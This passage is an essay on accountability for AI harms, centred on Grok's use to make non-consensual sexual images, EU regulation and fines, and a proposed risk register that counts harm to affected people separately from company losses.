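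X itself made the quickest changes, under pressure from governments and the public. It first limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. Payment details may help the police identify an abuser, but anyone willing to pay could still use the function. A few days later X announced its editing block and its location-based limits. None of this removed images that people had already copied. The dispute was still unresolved ten months later, in November 2026, when Amani Al-Khatahtbeh and two American states filed lawsuits.

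EU lawmakers responded by amending the AI Act to ban AI "nudification" apps. The ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026. The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties, so the affair sped up protection for people in sexual images while protection for welfare and job applicants was delayed. Breaking the Act's prohibitions can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

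A ban has an advantage over a risk assessment because a developer can't use a low risk score to justify offering a banned product. The ban is easiest to apply to an app sold for undressing people in images. It is harder to apply to a general image editor such as Grok's, because the same function can change the colour of a coat, and regulators will have to decide how good the editor's safeguards must be. A woman shown in such an image can now complain to a regulator about the tool as well as the image, but she still has to rely on other laws for compensation.

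The table compares what these regimes offer someone in her position, or someone whom an AI system judges or a contractor employs.

| Regime | Harm covered | Who can trigger action | Main sanction | Result for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French vigilance law | Serious harm from the company, its subsidiaries and its suppliers; customers' use is disputed | Anyone with a sufficient interest | Court order, daily penalty, damages | A better plan, or compensation if vigilance would have prevented the harm |
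| EU due diligence directive, from July 2029 | Harm in the company's operations and chain of activities, but not from customers' use as such | Anyone with a substantiated concern can alert the authority | Fines of up to 3% of turnover | Remedy from a company that caused the harm alone or jointly; damages depend on national law |
| German supply-chain law | Harm in the company's own business and supply chain | An affected person can apply to BAFA | Fines of up to 2% of turnover for the largest companies | BAFA can order the company to act; no damages under the law itself |
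| AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights | Regulators; anyone can complain | For developers, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | An explanation of some decisions, but no compensation |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Large-scale harm from the most capable models | The AI Office; companies that build on a model can complain | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | No individual remedy |
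| AI Act, nudification ban | AI-made sexual images of people without their consent | Regulators; anyone can complain | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | Fewer such tools; existing images remain |
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Systemic risks from the largest platforms and search engines | The Commission; users can complain to a national regulator | Up to 6% of turnover | A safer service; users can seek compensation separately |

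## An AI risk assessment that keeps harm to people separate

Fines and damages work by making harm expensive. If they are high enough, a company's ordinary risk register will rank a harm to people near the top, and the company doesn't have to change how it assesses risk. Alternatively, the company can assess harm to people in a separate register, where neither costs nor profits can change the ranking.

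### How high the price would have to be

The loss formula, p × t × a × K, can show how large a fine or award would have to be. Suppose the harm to people is worth H in money. The company will take it fully into account only if H equals the chance of being traced (t), times the chance that somebody then acts (a), times the cost they impose (K). The cost therefore has to be

K = H / (t × a)

For the sexual images in the earlier example, t was 0.2 and a was 0.1. If the harm is worth €1 million, the cost has to be €50 million, because the company pays only one time in fifty. The EU's maximum fine for nudification tools is €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, which reaches €50 million only for companies with a turnover above about €714 million. A small developer with a popular generator could therefore still expect to pay less than the harm is worth.

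Lawmakers can also raise t and a. If watermarks doubled the chance of tracing an image, the necessary cost would fall to €25 million. Legal aid would lower it further, and so would regulators who act without waiting for a victim to sue.

The great advantage of pricing is that it works even on managers who care only about money. Allmendinger and colleagues, who favour this approach, note that Britain's Ofcom can fine online services up to 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue. A regulator could in principle also fine a company for a diffuse harm that gives no individual a claim, such as the damage to independent Turkish news outlets. But the formula requires a value for H, and nobody has a good way to price a country's loss of independent news.

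Fines also have to withstand political and legal challenges. In late 2025, the EU fined X €120 million, the first fine under its Digital Services Act. The fine was for misleading "verified" badges and for failings in X's advertising archive and in researchers' access to data (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026, *Click, Branch, Audit*). X has asked an EU court to annul it. The US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X's case (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Companies that expect governments to fight over such fines will assume a low value of *a*. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has.

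Disclosure to investors adds less than fines do. Of the 9,001 AI incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 6,771 involved no company registered with the US securities regulator. Disclosure may even reduce what harm costs a company. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which share prices reacted less to AI incidents if the company had already disclosed the risk. They also cite a more encouraging case, in which an independent audit measured how well AI systems worked for people, not what the companies might lose. After the audit published the gaps in the systems' error rates, the providers narrowed them.

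Some of the harm can remain even when a company expects high legal costs from it. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that SpaceX estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million. In the same week of June, Wired still found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's website, five months after xAI had announced restrictions. That is far fewer than in January, so the prospect of such costs may well have helped, but it did not get the remaining images removed.

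### What separation depends on

A separate register can include harms that no court or regulator will ever make the company pay for. But the company will act on those harms only if it accepts a limit on its profits, as Fasterling thinks it must, or if an outsider enforces one. A board that accepts such a limit can drop it if the company loses customers to a rival.

Data protection offers some evidence of how assessing harm to people works in practice. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to assess the risks to people's rights before they process personal data in high-risk ways, so these assessments are supposed to start from the affected person. For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 professionals from 17 countries who carry out or oversee these assessments. Eleven said that the people whose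 data is at stake rarely or never take part, and five said they involve them. One had never involved them because clients "didn't see the reason". Several said organisations mostly do the assessment as an afterthought, when changes are harder to make.

The professionals disagreed about whether to keep the assessment separate. One warned that merging a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) into a general business analysis would "reduce the DPIA to 1 or 2 KPIs" (key performance indicators). Others recommended merging it into wider processes, and another described assessments that nobody shared internally and everyone forgot. The interviewees came from the researchers' own networks and referrals, so their answers don't describe the whole profession, but both dangers are plausible. A company should therefore measure harm to people separately and make a product's release depend on the result.

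Fines are useful here too, as a penalty for skipping the process. A regulator can see that an image generator's risk register has no entry for the people in the photographs without putting a value on a woman's distress. It can also raise the fine until leaving those people out is never profitable.

### HUDERIA and ISO/IEC 42005

The most detailed public method is the *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. The method covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has four elements.

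1. Context analysis. A team describes the system, lists the people it may affect, looks for factors that make harm more likely, and makes a first estimate of severity and probability. For low-risk systems it can stop there.
2. Stakeholder engagement. The team considers whose views it lacks, including how its members' own backgrounds limit what they notice, and then consults people.
3. Impact assessment. For each harm, the team examines scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and which groups would suffer most.
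4. Mitigation plan. The team tries to avoid the harm, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier situation, and compensates them only if nothing else works. Where appropriate, it also sets up access to remedy.

HUDERIA has much of what a separate register of harms to people needs. The assessment team rates each harm for each affected group, and the summary form has columns for the area of concern, the harm, the result and the mitigation, but none for the company's losses. The team repeats the assessment as the system or its surroundings change.

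Profit can still influence the assessment through the "zero questions", which help the team decide whether to build the system at all. The team considers whether the benefits outweigh the risks, including how far the system will meet the deployer's needs and expectations. For the owner of an image generator, those needs include subscribers. The team also considers whether the system is incompatible with human rights, which should rule out an app sold for undressing strangers but may not rule out a general photo editor. Engagement is optional and the method is non-binding, so a company can use only the parts it likes.

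While HUDERIA was still a proposal, ECNL and Data & Society, two organisations that study AI accountability, warned that a workable method would take significant development and testing. A Council of Europe (2024) presentation mentions a piloting programme. By February 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance*, experts were still discussing usability, complaint mechanisms and what private companies need. The published text leaves the detailed engagement materials for later in 2026. None of these documents names an AI system that changed because of HUDERIA.

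ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from May 2025, gives companies guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect individuals, groups and society. ISO (2025) recommends doing this from design until after release. The benefits it lists are mostly for the company, including stakeholder trust, better internal decisions and alignment with compliance frameworks. According to IEC (2025), the standard's co-publisher, it also explains how to make the assessment part of an organisation's AI risk management. Integration could give the assessment a budget, or reduce it to a few performance figures. In *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, the law firm CMS presents the standard to clients by starting with legal exposure and reputational harm. The standard costs 181 Swiss francs, so anyone who wants to check a company against it has to buy it first.

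Governments have tried similar tools. *Pilots for the Impact Assessment Human Rights and Algorithms* (2025) covers 16 pilots of a fundamental rights assessment for algorithms by Dutch public bodies, but the summary lists no resulting changes. Companies have published few assessments of particular AI products. One exception is a summary of the consultancy BSR's 2019 human rights assessment of Google's celebrity recognition tool. Google offered the tool only to approved media and entertainment companies and let celebrities opt out. An assessment should produce limits like these, set before release, although celebrities are easier to list and consult than strangers in photographs.

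### A register whose rows are people

A better procedure can combine the group-by-group ratings from HUDERIA, gross risk from the French courts and outside audits from the Digital Services Act. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the developer of the image generator wants to let users edit uploaded photographs. It expects users to try to undress real people 100,000 times a month, with about four attempts against each person, so they would target about 25,000 people. Outside testers find that the filter stops 96 per cent of attempts.

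| People affected | Gravity (1–5) | Can anyone undo the harm? | People harmed per month, without safeguards | With tested safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults whom users try to undress | 5 | No, once copies spread | 24,000 | 3,600 |
| Children whom users try to undress | 5 | No, once copies spread | 1,000 | 150 |
| Moderators who review flagged images | 3 | Partly, with treatment | 0 | 40 |
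| Users whose harmless edits the filter blocks | 1 | Yes | 0 | 20,000 |

The filter misses 4 per cent of attempts but fails to protect about 15 per cent of the people, because users try again. If each attempt is independent, the chance that the filter stops all four is 0.96⁴, or about 85 per cent. The true share of people harmed is probably higher, since a user who finds a workaround can repeat it, and Clubic reports that guides to getting around Grok's restrictions circulate publicly.

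In a register organised by business unit, the images might appear under "photo editing" and the moderators under "outsourcing", and nobody would see that a safeguard for one group harms another. Separate rows also keep a small group from being overlooked within a larger one. Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images from the Grok scandal at 23,000 or more, which is less than 1 per cent of the estimated 3 million sexualised images. A company could still hide harm by merging everyone into "the public" or leaving a group out, so outsiders need the power to add rows.

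Showing the figures with and without safeguards prevents an untested filter from making the danger look small. The company could get around this by testing the filter with clumsy requests that are easy to catch. The outside testers should choose the requests themselves, including known workarounds, and publish the failure rate.

The register has no column for the company's loss, so the harm to a woman who can't afford a lawyer counts as much as the harm to one who can. The finance department can keep a separate list of lawsuits and fines. If xAI won money from the Grok user it is suing, its finances would improve, but a register like this one wouldn't change. Staff who know what a fix would cost may still quietly lower a score from 5 to 3. People without revenue targets should therefore do the scoring and write down their reasons, and an outsider should rescore a sample.

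### A limit that revenue can't move

Some harms need a limit as well as a rank. For example, the developer might bar the release of any feature if tests show that more than one in 1,000 of the people whom users target would suffer an irreversible harm with a gravity of 4 or 5. Here the figure is about one in seven, so the feature fails regardless of how much it would earn. If users make four attempts per person, the filter would have to stop about 99.975 per cent of attempts to meet the limit. That may not be achievable, so the developer could instead block changes to clothing in photographs of real people and have the testers check that the block works.

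The limit prevents a company from treating a large enough profit as a reason to accept grave harm to strangers. But one in 1,000 would still mean 25 people harmed a month, and 250 if use grew tenfold, so the rule also needs a ceiling on the number of people. Any such figure is a moral judgement, so a regulator should set it, or at least an outside panel with members from the groups at risk, before the company has revenue forecasts it could use to dispute it.

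A company would most likely get around the limit by granting itself exceptions. One professional told Wairimu and colleagues that senior leaders formally accept high risks that staff can't reduce in time. Another said that projects can go ahead before safeguards are finished, with the organisation temporarily accepting the remaining risk. In both cases, the organisation accepts a risk that other people bear. Only the outside reviewer should be able to grant an exception to the limit, and each exception should be public and have an end date.

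### Consultation, remedy and outside review

The developer should record whom it consulted, what they said in their own words, and what it changed as a result. Suppose a support group for victims of image abuse demands that the developer block clothing edits, accept reports from people without an account, and drop photo editing altogether. The developer agrees to the first two and rejects the third, because people also use the editor to repair old family pictures. Readers can still see the rejected demand in the record. The developer could still pick agreeable groups or list trivial changes, so the consulted groups should be able to add their own statement to the published record, and the reviewer should ask who is missing from it.

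The developer also has to plan and fund remedies for the people harmed before release. At the limit of 25 people a month, 300 people a year would need help. If removing copies, psychological care and compensation cost an average of €10,000 per person, the fund needs €3 million a year. An independent administrator should hold the money, so that the women don't have to wait for a lawsuit or hope that the company stays solvent. If the filter performs ten times worse than in the tests, the fund will need €30 million a year. The developer must top up the fund or suspend the feature when money runs short, and must not exceed the limit even if the fund could cover more people.

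A company could make the fund almost worthless by demanding proof that women can't provide or a promise not to sue. Payments should leave a woman's legal claims intact, unlike the settlement in the Yves Rocher case.

The Digital Services Act already provides a model for outside review. Under the Act, independent auditors check whether the largest platforms meet their duties to assess and reduce risks, as Sekwenz and colleagues explain in *Doing Audits Right?* (2025). An audit requirement alone is not enough, because X already had these duties when users began using Grok to undress people in images. The platforms pay their auditors, and Sekwenz and colleagues note that the law does not specify how to assess risks to fundamental rights.

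Sekwenz and colleagues have built a step-by-step toolkit for such assessments. It requires assessors to state at what point a problem counts as serious. Where relevant, they must do this separately for users in vulnerable positions, so that averages don't hide problems affecting those users. The team developed the toolkit in three workshops with 4, 11 and 20 experts, using fictional users. Nobody has yet shown that using it would reveal problems that a real platform's audit missed.

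Affected people also need a way to challenge the register themselves. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that affected communities need enough information to test whether safeguards work in practice. Anyone should be able to ask the reviewer to add a group or correct a score, without first proving an injury. The reviewer would have to answer by a deadline and could suspend a feature that exceeds the limit. A company that chose its own reviewer could pick a lenient one or restrict what the reviewer sees, so a regulator should assign the reviewer and collect the fee from the company.

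### Objections

The procedure is slow and expensive. Wairimu and colleagues' interviewees worried about assessment fatigue, and one said that consulting people costs too much when a company holds data on millions of them. Most AI systems don't need the full procedure, and a short questionnaire with specific questions can identify those that do. One interviewee warned that broad yes-or-no questions let a project avoid a full assessment. A project team can easily answer no to "Does this system affect human rights?", but anyone can check the answer to "Can a user upload a photograph of another person?" Companies that use the same model could also share one assessment of the risks they have in common.

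Delay also makes subscribers wait for the feature, and a rival may release it first. If the rival's tool does the same harm, the woman gains little from one developer's restraint. This is a good reason for a law that binds all developers, such as the EU's nudification ban, but it does little to justify any developer ignoring the limit.

A company also cannot list every use in advance, though many harmful uses are easy to foresee, as the use of Grok to undress people in photos was. To limit harm from uses it did not foresee, the company can release a feature in stages. With the numbers above, offering photo editing to 1 per cent of users would harm about 38 people in the first month instead of nearly 3,800. Those 38 people would be harmed in a trial they never agreed to join, so a staged release suits unknown dangers better than known ones. The OECD also includes a response plan among the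 preparations for deployment, so that staff could withdraw a feature quickly.

The register could become defensive paperwork. Among the interviewees who described how thorough these assessments are, about half used or had seen a lightweight version, which some compared to ticking boxes. Twelve of the 26 had no explicit standard for a good assessment. One said that without testing, it was very hard to know whether the answers were accurate. A short register with figures that outsiders can reproduce is therefore more useful than a long description of policies. A company can still produce good figures for the harms it knows how to measure and neglect the others.

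Lawyers will object that keeping an honest register is legally risky. It would record that the developer expected to harm 3,600 adults a month, and a woman who sued could use that as evidence against the developer, much as the workers in Turkey used the company's audit and e-mails. Keeping registers out of court would encourage honesty but deprive her of her best evidence. A better compromise is for regulators to reduce fines for companies that recorded a risk and acted on it, while leaving compensation unchanged. Where the law requires a register, omitting a risk can also count against the company. Where it doesn't, saying nothing may still be legally safer.

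A strict limit could also block systems that do far more good than harm. Suppose a medical AI saves 1,000 lives a year, but its errors kill five people who would otherwise have lived. The limit should let the reviewer weigh the lives saved against those deaths, but not the company's profit. The reviewer could allow such a system if no safer design would save as many people and the company compensates the families of those killed by its errors. One of Wairimu and colleagues' interviewees argued that privacy harms and benefits can't be compared because they fall on different people. Listing benefits by group would at least show who gains and who loses. Patients may accept a small risk for a better chance of survival, but the woman in the photograph gets nothing in return.

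Rare catastrophes fit badly into a register whose rows are groups of people, because a pandemic that someone starts with the help of AI would affect everyone. Developers should keep their separate safety frameworks for such dangers and let either the framework or the register process stop a release. The two processes will sometimes conflict. If a developer scans all private conversations for signs of work on biological weapons, its catastrophe team will count the scanning as a safeguard, while the team that keeps the register will record it as a harm to users' privacy. Someone independent of both teams then has to decide how much scanning the danger justifies.
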